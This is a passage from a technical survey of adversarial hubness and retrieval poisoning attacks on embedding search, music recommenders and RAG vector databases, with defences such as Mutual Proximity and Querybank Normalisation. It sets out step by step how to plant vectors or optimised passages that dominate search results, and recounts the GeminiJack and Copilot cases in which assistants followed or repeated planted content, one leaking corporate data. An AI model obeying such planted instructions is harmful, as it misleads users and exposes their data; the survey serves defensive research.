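Substitute captions work better for concept-specific hubs, because a description of a dog is much the same in any collection. Cluster-based hubs made from video captions ranked first for 91.1% of the MS COCO queries in the same cluster, and those made from descriptions of sounds did so for 96.7%. However, the researchers formed the clusters from both collections together, which gave the attacker some help choosing suitable captions.

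Knowing the encoder's family therefore matters most, because the transfer attack fails almost completely without it. Knowing what people search for matters second most, because it affects how many queries a universal hub reaches, but an attacker can often guess the searches well enough for a single subject. The size of the perturbation matters much less. When the limit was halved from 16/255 to 8/255, the hub still ranked first for 62.8% of queries, and raising the limit to 64/255 increased that share only to 91.5%.

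The table omits attackers who have neither the encoder nor real queries, although many outsiders would be in that position. Each handicap would probably make the other worse.

### Later attacks on shared embeddings

*GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) examines what happens when another model writes a caption from the altered image's embedding. The attack aims at one chosen label instead of the average of many queries. Moving the embedding closer to the label did not always make the captioner more likely to mention it. Also keeping the embedding nearer to the region of ordinary images helped, raising success from 44.0% to 57.4% in one test. This adjustment made almost no difference when images were classified by their most similar label, since the attack succeeded every time with or without it, so an attacker who only wants to rank high can skip it.

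Other researchers have attacked retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched by similarity search. *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025) considers an attacker who manipulates which images the system fetches for a user's typed question. *FAIRP* (2026) describes a similar attack that alters only images, without adding malicious text.

The modality gap could also help detect attacks, because an item that crosses it matches unusually many queries from another modality. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) includes a check for this.

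### Audio-text models and music

No published study appears to have tested universal hubs on search engines that find music from text, although these engines use the same kind of shared space. *MuLan* (2022), for example, describes a model that ranks 100,000 recordings by their similarity to a playlist's title or description.

One reason to expect these systems to be vulnerable is that their models, often called CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining), also have a modality gap. In *COMET*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the distance between the average sound and the average text accounts for only part of this gap. Much of the rest lies in directions that carry information about sound alone or text alone.

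Matches between text and music are also weak. *SLAP* (Guinot, Riou and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on about 1,000 music clips, and the best one ranked the right clip first for only 6.0% of descriptions. ImageBind did somewhat better on everyday sounds, but an adversarial hub still came first in half of the searches. The paper's own model has a smaller gap than comparable CLAP models, so it would be a useful test of whether closing the gap protects a music search engine.

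The closest evidence comes from *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, in which Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) attacked CLAP-based systems without sending them any queries. They prepared sounds using four public CLAP models, then tested those sounds on other systems. In one test, each sound had to reach the top ten for a single chosen description, which is much easier than matching thousands of queries.

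Adding noise to an existing recording succeeded in only 6.1% of attempts on an independently trained encoder. Torp and colleagues then used a generative model to produce a new recording of the same kind of sound, such as a different cat's meow, and steered it towards the chosen description. This succeeded in 52.0% of attempts on AudioCaps but only 8.9% on a second collection, Clotho. In classification tests, the new recordings also survived MP3 compression and resampling better than the added noise did.

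This is relevant to musicians because they can write a new song instead of disguising an old one. In principle, a generator steered towards the average query could produce a normal-sounding song that becomes a hub even on an encoder the musician does not have. Nobody has shown this yet, and Torp and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their attack works on models made specifically for music.

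Recommenders that compare songs with songs lack the gap that makes text search vulnerable. *Nearest but Not Dearest* (2026) describes a recommender used commercially at Feed.fm, which supplies licensed music to other companies' apps. The recommender finds the nearest neighbours of audio embeddings and learns from human curators' judgements instead of listeners' behaviour.

Natural hubs are fairly mild in at least one such space. Salvy and colleagues used a CLAP encoder on the Free Music Archive, a public collection of songs. The top 1% of tracks appeared in 4.9 times as many nearest-neighbour lists as the average track, and 9% of tracks appeared in none, compared with a third on Soundpark. But the strongest natural hub in ImageBind was also modest, and an adversarial hub there was far stronger. The results on the bird photos are a better guide to song-to-song recommendation. In those results,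 the hub rarely came first but often made the top ten, which may be enough for a musician if the service shows or plays the whole list.

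## Planting vectors at the centre of a database

In the attacks on Soundpark and on image search, the attacker alters a real song or picture until its embedding lands in a useful place. An attacker who can store an embedding directly only has to find the centre of the data and insert a vector there. Li and colleagues call this the Black-Hole Attack.

The target is a vector database, a program that stores embeddings together with the records they represent, such as passages of text. When someone sends a query, an embedding model turns it into a vector, an index finds the nearest stored vectors, and the database returns their records. A major use is RAG, which lets a company's chatbot answer from documents that were not in the language model's training data. But an attacker who gets a passage into the search results also gets it into the model's prompt.

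Normally, the embedding model computes each stored vector from its text. The search compares only vectors, so it works the same way even if someone has attached unrelated text to one of them.

### The attack step by step

The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Collect vectors that show where the documents or queries lie.
2. Divide them into clusters with *k*-means, a method that alternates between assigning each vector to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its vectors.
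3. Create several new vectors at each cluster's centroid, shifting each one by a tiny random amount.
4. Attach a text to each new vector, such as a false claim or a phishing link, and insert both into the database.

The attack doesn't require an embedding of the attacker's text, so the text can be fluent and about anything. An attacker who controls only the text, by contrast, often has to add odd strings of words to move its embedding.

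The averaging in step 2 is essential. In one test, Li and colleagues gave *k*-means only one sample vector per cluster, so each "centroid" was the position of a stored document. The planted vectors then took less than 2% of the top-ten places, compared with 53% to 77% when *k*-means used all the vectors. The image attack also failed when Zhang and colleagues aimed it at the most central caption instead of the average caption.

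### One centre or thousands

Li and colleagues measure the damage in two ways. If *m*(*q*) is the number of planted vectors among the ten results for query *q*, and *Q* is the set of test queries, then

$$\text{share of top-ten places}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{m(q)}{10}$$

The attack success rate is the share of queries with at least one planted vector in the top ten.

In the tests, the attacker usually added vectors equal to 1% of the database. These took about 30% of the top-ten places when they were all put at the global centroid, and up to about 80% when they were divided among the cluster centroids.

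One reason for the difference is that, in a large database, real documents on a query's subject often lie closer to the query than an average over all subjects does. The centre of a cluster on that subject is harder for them to outrank.

A single centre also wastes most of the planted vectors. HotpotQA has 5.2 million passages, so 1% is about 52,000 vectors. A result list has only ten places, so if all 52,000 vectors sit at nearly the same point, about ten of them would have almost the same effect. By planting vectors at the centre of each cluster, the attacker can fill a different list in each region. Most of the clusters held a few hundred to 2,000 stored vectors, and 1% of a cluster of 1,000 is ten vectors, just enough to fill a list.

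This would explain why adding more than 1% brought almost no further gain. The table gives the share of top-ten places with vectors from Contriever, an embedding model for text search:

| Added vectors | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41.3% | 17.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.5% | 69.0% | 41.8% | 40.7% |
| 1.0% | 77.0% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| 1.5% | 77.5% | 53.3% | 55.2% |

Natural Questions pairs questions with passages from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO pairs real web searches with passages from web pages. Li and colleagues describe the planted vectors as a small number, but they are few only in proportion to the database. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, so 1% is 88,000 vectors.

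### Results by data set

The main test gave the attacker a copy of every stored vector. The table shows the share of top-ten places at 1% added vectors, with the attack success rate in brackets:

| Data set | Contriever | BGE | GTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% (93.4%) | 72.7% (94.4%) | 68.1% (90.4%) |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% (72.6%) | 57.9% (80.3%) | 47.2% (69.9%) |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% (72.1%) | 29.6% (46.2%) | 30.5% (48.1%) |

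The figure of about 80% for cluster centres is for HotpotQA, the collection most favourable to the attack of the three. On MS MARCO with BGE or GTE, two other text embedding models, more than half of the queries returned no planted vector.

When the attack affects a query, planted vectors usually fill most of the result list. Among affected queries, they held an average of 8.2 of the ten places on HotpotQA with Contriever, and 6.4 on MS MARCO with BGE. This is to be expected when the copies sit close together, because a query near one of them is near the others too.

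The attack works less well on queries that have close matches among the real documents, which may partly explain the weaker results on MS MARCO. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, suspect that models are easier to attack through queries unlike those in their training data, and note that Contriever was not trained on MS MARCO. If BGE and GTE were trained on it, that would help explain why Contriever was so much more vulnerable on that dataset.

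The attack's success also depends on the stored vectors. Li and colleagues tried it on three older collections, SIFT, DEEP and SPACEV, whose vectors have only 96 to 128 dimensions, and it took 11% to 26% of the top-ten places. This agrees with the centroid theorem, under which a centre needs enough dimensions to outrank stored vectors, but these collections also differ from modern text embeddings in other ways.

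The type of index makes little difference to the attack. Comparing a query with every stored vector is slow, so large databases rarely do it. Li and colleagues tested three faster methods: HNSW, which follows links from vector to vector; IVF-Flat, which searches only the nearest clusters; and IVF-PQ, which also compresses the vectors. On HotpotQA with Contriever, the planted vectors took 80.9%, 80.0% and 75.4% of the places respectively, compared with 77.0% in an exact search. A good index finds nearly the same neighbours as an exact search, so it also finds the planted vectors. Extreme compression reduced their share to around 50% but also made ordinary searches less accurate.

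The attack still worked on MS MARCO v2, a collection of 138 million documents. With Contriever, planted vectors took 64.0% of the top-ten places and reached 75.6% of queries, more than on the smaller MS MARCO. Clustering is feasible at this size, as 100 million vectors took less than three hours on one high-end graphics processor. But if the attacker again adds 1%, that means planting about 1.4 million vectors. The test also used only Contriever, the most vulnerable of the three models on the smaller MS MARCO.

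A database's contents also change after an attack. Deleting up to half of the documents made the planted vectors slightly more effective, because it removed competing documents. Adding unrelated documents, half as many as were in the original collection, barely changed the result on MS MARCO but cut the planted vectors' share on HotpotQA to 33%, less than half its previous level.

### Four levels of access

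An attacker often can't copy the whole database, so Li and colleagues tested four levels of access:

| What the attacker has | Source of the centroids | Share of top-ten places |
|---|---|---|
| A full export of the database | All stored vectors | 30–77%, depending on data set and model |
| A partial export, here 10% | The exported vectors | 62% on HotpotQA, 26% on Natural Questions, 19% on MS MARCO |
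| No export, but the same embedding model | Queries from public data sets | Over 30% on 10 of 14 data sets |
| A public data set that includes embeddings | The vectors in that data set | 71–76% on three data sets |

An attacker with a leaked 10% export of the database gets 80% of the full effect on HotpotQA, but only about half on Natural Questions and about a third on MS MARCO.

In the last case, the attacker does not access the victim's database. Platforms such as Hugging Face host collections of documents with ready-made embeddings, so users don't have to compute their own. The attacker downloads a collection, adds the planted vectors and uploads the altered version. Anyone who loads it into a database also loads the hubs. Li and colleagues tested this on a million DBpedia entries with OpenAI embeddings, a set of emoji descriptions and a set of Wikipedia articles. Planted vectors appeared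 in the results for 94% to 99% of queries.

### Why public queries can work better than the stored vectors

An attacker with no export uses surrogate queries, which are questions from public data sets that stand in for real users' queries. The attacker embeds them with the same model the victim uses and plants vectors at the centres of the query clusters. On HotpotQA, these vectors took 93.4% of the top-ten places, compared with 77.0% for the attacker with a full export. On Natural Questions they took 81.5%, compared with 52.9%, and on a collection of claims about climate change they took 98.3%.

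Less access gives a better result because the attacker needs to be close to queries, and the stored vectors represent documents. Questions are usually short and similar in form, so their embeddings tend to cluster together, somewhat apart from those of the documents. The centre of a document cluster can therefore be some distance from questions about those documents. A centre computed from questions lies nearer to them, where there are few documents to rank above it. The gap between image and caption embeddings helps an attacker in much the same way.

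Surrogate queries did worse than a full export on MS MARCO, where they took 39.0% of the places. They took 81.5% on the 138-million-document version, for which Li and colleagues added four million English web searches to the pool of surrogates. These searches didn't include any of the test queries but were probably similar to them, so some of the improvement may have come from a better pool.

The method took no more than 30% of the places on four of the 14 data sets: SCIDOCS, Quora, TREC-COVID and ArguAna. In all four, queries and documents had high average similarities, from 0.59 to 0.95. On Quora, for example, the task is to find duplicates of a question, so the stored items are also questions. They already lie in the same region as the queries, and the planted vectors compete with them for places.

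This explanation fits Quora and ArguAna well; ArguAna matches arguments with counterarguments. It is less convincing for TREC-COVID, where people search scientific articles about a single disease. The high similarity there may come from the shared subject, and general public queries may be a poor guide to such a specialised collection.

### The effect on a chatbot's answers

Li and colleagues also attacked the database behind LongRAG, a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Its F1 score, which compares the words in each answer with those in the correct one, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA, from 44.5 to 33.3 on 2WikiMQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue. All three datasets contain questions that require facts from more than one document, so losing a single passage can spoil an answer.

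LongRAG can also rerank its results by rescoring a larger set of candidates and keeping the best. The attack success rate stayed above 80% even with the largest set tested.

These scores show that the answers got worse, but they do not measure how often the model repeated the attacker's claims, which would depend on the text attached to the vectors. A false statement about one company would be irrelevant to most of the questions that retrieve it, so the model might ignore it. Hidden instructions could do harm on any question if the model followed them.

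### Attacks that have to write real text

Many services accept documents from outsiders but compute the embeddings themselves. An attacker then has to write a text whose embedding is near the centre of the database. This is harder than altering an image, because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by tiny amounts.

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) start with an ordinary passage of 50 tokens. At each step, their program picks a token at random and uses the gradient to estimate which replacement would most increase the passage's average similarity to a set of sample queries. It repeats this 5,000 times. To produce several passages, it first divides the queries into clusters and then writes one passage for each cluster.

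A single planted passage appeared in the top 20 for 84% of new queries on Natural Questions when the attack targeted the model Contriever. One passage reached at most 1% of these queries on the other four models tested, and 50 passages reached 19% to 81%. With 500 passages, about 0.02% of the collection, the attack reached at least half the queries on every model. Passages written for one model almost never worked on another.

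Ben-Tov and Sharif improved on this method with an attack called GASLITE. Each passage opens with the attacker's message, which stays fixed, followed by a trigger of 100 tokens that the program optimises. The target is the average embedding of some sample queries. In each of 100 rounds, the program:

1. makes 50 variants of the trigger, each with one random token changed, and averages their gradients to get a more reliable estimate;
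2. chooses 20 positions in the trigger and tries up to 128 promising tokens at each;
3. rejects any change that would give different tokens once the passage is written out as text and read back in;
4. keeps the token that brings the passage closest to the target.

Step 3 matters because the attacker submits text, not tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the earlier method often became much less effective at this step.

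In tests of nine models on MS MARCO, the attack's success depended mainly on how varied the targeted queries were. A passage written for one known query always came first for that query. To target a subject such as Harry Potter, the attacker used half of the queries about it to write ten passages, about one millionth of the collection. On six of the nine models, at least one of these passages reached the top ten for more than half of the remaining queries, averaged over eight subjects. When the attack targeted queries on all subjects, a single passage had no effect, and 100 passages reached 5% to 20% of queries on most models.

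Ben-Tov and Sharif tested how much the need to write real text limits the attacker by simulating a perfect version of their attack, which inserts the average query vectors directly. This is essentially Li and colleagues' surrogate attack. When the target was a single subject, the real passages were nearly as successful as the perfect vectors, so writing text was not the main obstacle. For general queries, the simulation showed that success would keep rising beyond 100 passages.

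Much of the Black-Hole Attack's greater reach may therefore come from the number of items it inserts. On MS MARCO it adds 88,000 vectors, while GASLITE adds 100 passages. It can add this many because each vector takes almost no computation once the clustering is done, whereas every GASLITE passage requires its own lengthy optimisation.

Li and colleagues also say, too harshly, that earlier attacks depend on knowing users' queries and generalise poorly to new ones. Zhong and colleagues used questions from Natural Questions to write 50 passages against Contriever, and these reached 94% of queries in a collection of financial questions. The surrogate attack relies on public queries in much the same way.

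Written passages can also work in complete applications. Ben-Tov and Sharif added ten of their Harry Potter passages to the text of the novels in OpenWebUI, a chat program that supports RAG. At least one passage appeared among the top three results for 65% of 20 test questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative about the character. In another test, ten passages promoting an invented phone brand reached the top ten for 76% of phone-related queries, while ten copies of the plain advertisement didn't reach it for any. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) later attacked one of OpenAI's proprietary embedding models with a method that doesn't need access to its internals.

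People can often spot such text. In a test reported in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators with research experience flagged 83% of passages written with Zhong and colleagues' method. They flagged only 15% of passages from a newer method that produces fluent text, but that method does not create hubs because it writes a separate document for each target query.

### Who could insert a vector

The four levels of access describe what the attacker can read. Unless the attack uses a poisoned public data set, the attacker must also be able to write vectors into the victim's database, which is a much stronger requirement than being able to submit a document. Someone with that permission may have simpler ways to do serious damage, such as replacing records. The Black-Hole Attack would still appeal to an intruder who wants to influence many answers without changing existing records.

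Reading the vectors is easier for someone who already has access to the database. Li and colleagues found that Weaviate and Milvus, two widely used vector databases, recommend or provide encryption for stored data but still return readable vectors through their normal interfaces. Security therefore depends mainly on who has access.

Poisoned public data sets are the most plausible route for an outsider, but the victim has to choose the altered version and use its embeddings unchanged. A user who computes new embeddings from the texts replaces the planted vectors with normal ones. Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often, estimating a price of $166 to $1,079 for 138 million documents with OpenAI's models. At that rate, a million similar documents would cost about $1 to $8, so many users can afford to compute their own embeddings instead of trusting a stranger's.

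### The Copilot and GeminiJack cases

Evidence of hub attacks on working products is scarcer than it may appear. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* begins its argument for a hub scanner with two "real-world attack incidents", one involving Microsoft 365 Copilot and the other Google's Gemini, but neither appears to have involved hubness. The paper calls them retrieval poisoning, a broader term for planting harmful content where a search will find it.

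*RAG Poisoning*, by security researchers at Zenity Labs, demonstrates an attack in which an employee gets a colleague's Copilot to name the wrong person as Microsoft's next chief executive. The employee writes a document that begins with the exact question "Who is the next CEO of Microsoft", adds text supporting the false answer, and shares the file with the colleague. Copilot indexes the file without the colleague opening it, and later repeats the false answer. The document matches because it contains the question, whereas a hub would also have appeared for unrelated questions.

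In June 2025, the security firm Noma found GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for companies. Paganini (2025) describes the attack in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*. An attacker shares a document, calendar invitation or email containing hidden instructions to search for sensitive terms such as "budget". When an employee later searches for budget plans, for example, Gemini retrieves the attacker's document and follows the instructions. It puts the data it finds into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sends the data to the attacker when it tries to load the image. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, Google responded by changing how the affected products interact with their retrieval and indexing systems.

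Here too, an ordinary subject match explains why the document was retrieved, and the harm came from the model following instructions in text it should have treated as data. Both cases show that getting a document into a company's search index can be as easy as sharing a file. They don't support the idea that outsiders can insert vectors, since the attacker supplied only ordinary content in each. An attacker could combine hidden instructions with hubness by writing a document that is also a hub. The instructions would then reach the model during searches on many subjects, rather than only when someone asks about budgets.

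## Requiring neighbours to be mutual

A hub can be on the neighbour lists of hundreds of songs, but its own list has room for only five, so most of those songs are not on it. A recommender can therefore weaken hubs by checking that two songs are each other's neighbours before it recommends one based on the other.

The strictest check keeps a recommendation only if each song is on the other's list. Flexer and Stevens tried this on 7,665 Soundpark songs in *Mutual proximity graphs for improved reachability in music recommendation*. All 291 hubs disappeared, since no song could be on more than five lists. But 4,566 songs, about 60% of the catalogue, were on no list, compared with 2,661 before. Simulated listening sessions, meant to last 20 songs, ran out of new recommendations after an average of 2.4. They then added just enough links to connect every song to the rest. Sessions still averaged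 4.5 songs, and one song was now on 145 lists.

### How Mutual Proximity works

Mutual Proximity replaces the yes-or-no check with a score between 0 and 1. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2011) introduced it for music in *Using Mutual Proximity to Improve Content-Based Audio Similarity*, and a fuller account followed in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (2012). To score songs *x* and *y*, the system counts the songs that are both farther from *x* than *y* is and farther from *y* than *x* is. It then divides by the number of songs in the catalogue, *n*:

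$$\mathrm{MP}(x,y)=\frac{\big|\{j:d_{x,j}>d_{x,y}\}\cap\{j:d_{y,j}>d_{y,x}\}\big|}{n}$$

Here *d* is the original distance, which on Soundpark is the symmetrised divergence. The recommender uses 1 − MP as the new distance and picks the five closest songs as before.

Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 songs, and a hub is song *x*'s tenth-nearest neighbour. The hub has so many close neighbours that only 300 songs are farther from it than *x* is, so its score with *x* is at most 0.3. Now take an ordinary song *y*, *x*'s 14th-nearest neighbour. There are 985 songs farther from *x* than *y* is, and 980 farther from *y* than *x* is. At least 985 + 980 − 1,000 = 965 songs must be in both groups, so *y*'s score with *x* is at least 0.965, and *y* ranks above the hub.

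In the toy catalogue of six songs, the same calculation reduces the number of lists containing song H from five to three. Song D, which was on none, now appears on C's list. The lists still have 12 places in total.

The formula also limits how many songs any one song can be close to, which the original distances do not. In a catalogue of 5,000, a song can score 0.99 or more only with its 50 nearest songs, wherever it lies.

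### Local scaling

Local scaling pursues the same aim with less information. It compares the distance between two songs with the distances each of them has to its own nearest neighbours. In the form that Schnitzer and colleagues tested, the new distance is

$$d'_{x,y}=\frac{d_{x,y}}{\sqrt{\mu_x\,\mu_y}}$$

where μₓ is the average distance from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours. A hub usually has very close neighbours, so its μ is small and its distances to other songs grow. Suppose *x* is at distance 10 from a hub and 11 from an ordinary song, and the values of μ are 9 for *x*, 6 for the hub and 10 for the ordinary song. The rescaled distances are 1.36 to the hub and 1.16 to the ordinary song, which is now the closer of the two.

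### Effects on natural hubs

Schnitzer and colleagues tried both methods on 30 data sets of text, images, music and biomedical measurements. Mutual Proximity reduced the average skewness of the k-occurrences from 2.5 to 0.29, and local scaling reduced it to 0.94. They also measured how often an item's five nearest neighbours predicted its label correctly. This accuracy often rose where hubness had been high, most of all in a collection of tweets about musicians, where Mutual Proximity raised it from 26.6% to 50.8%. It changed little where hubness had been low, and neither method caused a statistically significant loss on any data set.

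Neither method removes the cause of hubness. In tests on artificial data, Schnitzer and colleagues found no notable drop in intrinsic dimension after rescaling. The central songs remain central but appear in fewer neighbour lists.

On the 7,665 Soundpark songs, Mutual Proximity avoided the problems of the strict check. Flexer and Stevens report that the number of hubs fell from 291 to 2 and the number of anti-hubs from 2,661 to 641, while the largest hub appeared in 30 lists instead of 419. Simulated sessions averaged 19.5 of a possible 20 songs. They planned to install the method on the live site and survey its listeners, but their published results come from the catalogue alone.

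Feldbauer and Flexer (2018), in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, tested 12 methods on 50 data sets. They recommend Mutual Proximity, two forms of local scaling, and DisSimLocal, which corrects for how close each item is to the centre of its own neighbourhood. DisSimLocal reduced hubness the most on average but sometimes made the labels less accurate. Methods that score two items by the number of neighbours they share also reduced hubness but generally made the labels worse. A low hub count alone therefore does not show that a correction has kept the matches sensible.

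### Mutual Proximity under attack

These studies dealt with natural hubs. Hoedt and colleagues were the first to use Mutual Proximity as a defence against adversarial hubs, applying it to 5,000 songs from Soundpark.

Rescaling the unaltered catalogue cut the number of hubs from 202 to 3 and the number of anti-hubs from 1,663 to 408. The largest hub appeared in 35 lists, down from 393. Retrieval accuracy, which measures how closely a song's genre labels match those of its recommendations, rose from 43.7% to 47.7%. By this measure, the defence improves recommendations even when there are no attackers.

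Requiring neighbours to be mutual would also hinder uploaders who submit songs in bulk, hoping some will be natural hubs. A batch of 1,000 typical songs would contain fewer than one hub on average, instead of about 40.

Hoedt and colleagues first repeated the earlier attack on the undefended recommender, which promoted 2,206 songs, or 44.1% of the catalogue. They then switched on the defence and tried three adaptive attacks. In all three, a song counted as promoted only if it reached 25 lists under the rescaled distances.

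| Attack | Songs promoted | Mean SNR | Mean k-occurrence of promoted songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, no defence | 2,206 (44.1%) | 39.0 dB | 41.7 |
| Same objective, new stopping rule | 126 (2.5%) | 28.3 dB | 25.9 |
| Mutual Proximity in the objective | 18 (0.4%) | 42.9 dB | 26.5 |
| Mutual Proximity in the objective, no penalty on noise | 286 (5.7%) | 20.4 dB | 26.1 |

The simplest adaptation changes only the stopping rule and still reduces the divergence between the song and a hub. Reaching 25 lists now takes much more noise. The music in the promoted songs had about 680 times the energy of the noise, compared with about 8,000 times before the defence. According to Hoedt and colleagues, noise between 40 and 20 dB is perceptible at least when people compare the song with the original, but it does not noticeably change the song's essence. Listeners on a music site rarely have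 the original to compare, so the noise in many of these 126 songs might go unnoticed.

Another adaptation tries to raise the Mutual Proximity between the song and the hub directly. Like the k-occurrence, the exact score is a count and gives no gradient to follow. Hoedt and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smooth approximation:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{MP}}(x,t)=\frac1n\sum_i\max\big(\tanh(d_{x,i}-d_{x,t}),0\big)\cdot\max\big(\tanh(d_{t,i}-d_{t,x}),0\big)$$

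Here *t* is the target hub. The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as song *i* gets farther away than the comparison distance, so each term is close to 1 when the exact formula would count the song and 0 when it would not. This attack promoted only 18 songs, but its noise was barely audible.

Hoedt and colleagues then repeated the attack without the term that penalises the energy of the noise. This gave the highest success rate, 5.7%, and the worst sound. The mean signal-to-noise ratio was 20.4 dB, close to the level at which they describe noise as clearly perceptible or even disruptive. The standard deviation was 9.2 dB, so some songs were much noisier and others much cleaner.

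An attacker could try all three methods on a song and keep whichever worked. Some songs may be vulnerable to more than one method, so the combined success rate is between 5.7% and 8.6%, far below the original 44.1%.

The researchers also tested Mutual Proximity as a repair after an attack. They took the 2,206 songs promoted on the undefended recommender, added each one separately to the clean catalogue, and rescaled the distances. This returned 2,193 songs, or 99.4%, to the normal range of 1 to 24 lists. The attackers did not know about the defence, so this was an easier test for it than the adaptive attacks. The result shows that a service could switch the defence on later and undo most of the damage from songs it has already accepted.

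### How strong the attacks were

The test favoured the attacker in some respects. The adaptive attacks used full knowledge of the recommender and the catalogue, and Hoedt and colleagues raised the limit on each added value from 0.1 to 1.0. They also chose the settings that promoted the most songs. Other features of the test could have made the defence look stronger than it is.

Rescaling cut the number of songs that reach the threshold of 25 lists without an attack from 202 to three. On the defended recommender, a song that an attacker lifts from no lists to 24 would therefore be among the most recommended in the catalogue, yet the attack counts as a failure. Prinz and colleagues found that over 90% of songs gained places on the undefended recommender, including many that missed the threshold. Hoedt and colleagues do not give the corresponding figure for the defended one, so gains below the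 threshold may be common there too.

As in the original attack, the program stopped after 500 steps or when it reached the threshold, so an attacker could exceed the average of about 26 lists. Without the defence, songs overshot the threshold by an average of 17 lists, which suggests that the number of lists rises more slowly under Mutual Proximity.

The choice of target is a more serious weakness. Under Mutual Proximity, most of the old hubs are ordinary songs, so imitating one brings little benefit. Hoedt and colleagues say the target was the closest hub, but do not specify whether, with the defence on, they chose it from the original 202 hubs or the remaining three. If they chose from the three, many songs started far from any target. Either way, the program optimised closeness to one song, while the attacker wants a place on many lists. A better attack might look for songs whose fifth-best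 score is low and try to beat that score on as many lists as possible.

The smooth approximation may also have given the program little slope to follow. A song that fails either comparison contributes zero and has zero slope, and tanh is almost flat once a song is more than about three units farther away than the comparison distance. Only songs in the narrow band between provide a useful slope. If that slope is weak, the penalty on noise outweighs it and keeps the perturbation near zero, which would explain why so few songs succeeded and why their noise was so quiet. Removing the penalty raised the number of successes sixteenfold, which fits this explanation, although louder noise would probably help anyway.

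So none of the three attacks optimised the attacker's real goal with a reliable gradient. Schnitzer and colleagues' approximate version of Mutual Proximity, which treats a song's distances as normally distributed, is smooth everywhere and might give an attacker a better gradient.

The attacks also did not target the empty centre of the data. The limit built into the formula suggests that doing so would fail against Mutual Proximity. In the earlier example of 10,000 Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions, a point planted at the exact centre entered every list. Under Mutual Proximity, it scores only about 0.5 with a typical point, because half of the data lie farther from the centre than that typical point does. By the same normal approximation as before, the typical point's tenth-best score with ordinary neighbours is about 0.99. The planted point could enter another point's list only if at least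 99% of the data lay farther from the centre than that other point, so it could enter at most about 100 lists instead of 10,000.

Real catalogues are less regular than a Gaussian cloud. Songs that are not especially close to any others have low scores with all their neighbours, so an intruder could outrank those neighbours more easily. An attacker who uploads many songs could also influence the counts, because every upload is one of the *n* songs that the formula compares. Hoedt and colleagues altered one song at a time.

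No later study appears to have attacked Mutual Proximity on a music recommender. Hoedt and colleagues expect it to protect other recommenders with hubs, including those based on collaborative filtering, but they tested only Soundpark. The large drop in success is good evidence that Mutual Proximity works against the published attack and close variants of it. The 5.7% success rate depends on the attacks they chose, and a better attack could raise it.

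### The cost for a large catalogue

A catalogue of *n* songs has about *n*²/2 pairs, so computing every distance already takes quadratic time. Hoedt and colleagues describe Mutual Proximity as quadratic too, but Feldbauer and Flexer classify the exact version as cubic, since it must check up to *n* songs for every pair. They measured 1,382 seconds for 10,000 items on one processor core, not counting the time to compute the distances. With cubic growth, a million songs would take more than 40 years.

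A cheaper version stores only the mean and standard deviation of each song's distances. It treats the distances as normally distributed and the two songs' views of the catalogue as independent, so the score becomes a product of two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{MP}(x,y)\approx P(X>d_{x,y})\cdot P(Y>d_{x,y})$$

*X* is the distance from *x* to a random song, and *Y* is the distance from *y* to a random song. In the example of 1,000 songs, the two probabilities for the ordinary neighbour are about 0.985 and 0.980, and their product is again 0.965. This version took Feldbauer and Flexer 8 seconds for 10,000 items, and local scaling took 4 seconds.

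Both still need the distance between every pair of songs. Schnitzer and colleagues avoid this by estimating each song's mean and standard deviation from its distances to 30 randomly chosen songs. A million songs then require 30 million distances instead of 500 billion, and the number grows in proportion to the size of the catalogue. *Fast approximate hubness reduction for large high-dimensional data*, by Feldbauer, Leodolter and colleagues, presents further approximations whose time and memory use grow linearly with the number of items.

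Sampling weakens the correction somewhat. Schnitzer and colleagues tested the sampled version on 11,229 Soundpark songs, with a similarity measure that combined timbre and rhythm. The largest hub appeared on 70 lists instead of 242, and the share of songs on at least one list rose from 72.6% to 86.2%. The exact version left smaller hubs and fewer anti-hubs in the other Soundpark tests, although those used timbre alone. A large service would need an approximation, but Hoedt and colleagues attacked only the exact version, so their success rates may not apply to an approximate one.

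Once the service has rescaled its catalogue, it needs to do new calculations only when it adds songs. An attacker has to recalculate the scores at every step of the attack, which takes more computation as the catalogue grows.

Mutual Proximity suits a recommender like Soundpark's because the song a listener plays is in the catalogue, so the system can compare the distance between two songs with each song's distances to the rest of the catalogue. When someone types a search, the system can measure how far each item is from that query, but not from the queries other people might send. It would need a sample of those queries to determine whether an item is close to this query in particular or to all of them.

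## Correcting similarity scores in embedding search

A search service usually has a record of past queries, which can stand in for future ones. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, use a sample of typical queries to find the items that match too many of them, then lower those items' scores. They designed the method for natural hubs, and Zhang and colleagues later tested it against adversarial ones.

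### Querybank Normalisation

The system collects a bank of *N* queries, *b*₁ to *b*_N, and computes in advance how similar each item in the gallery is to each of them. When someone sends a query *q*, the system replaces its similarity *s*(*q*,*g*) to an item *g* with

$$\eta(q,g)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,s(q,g))}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\,s(b_i,g))}$$

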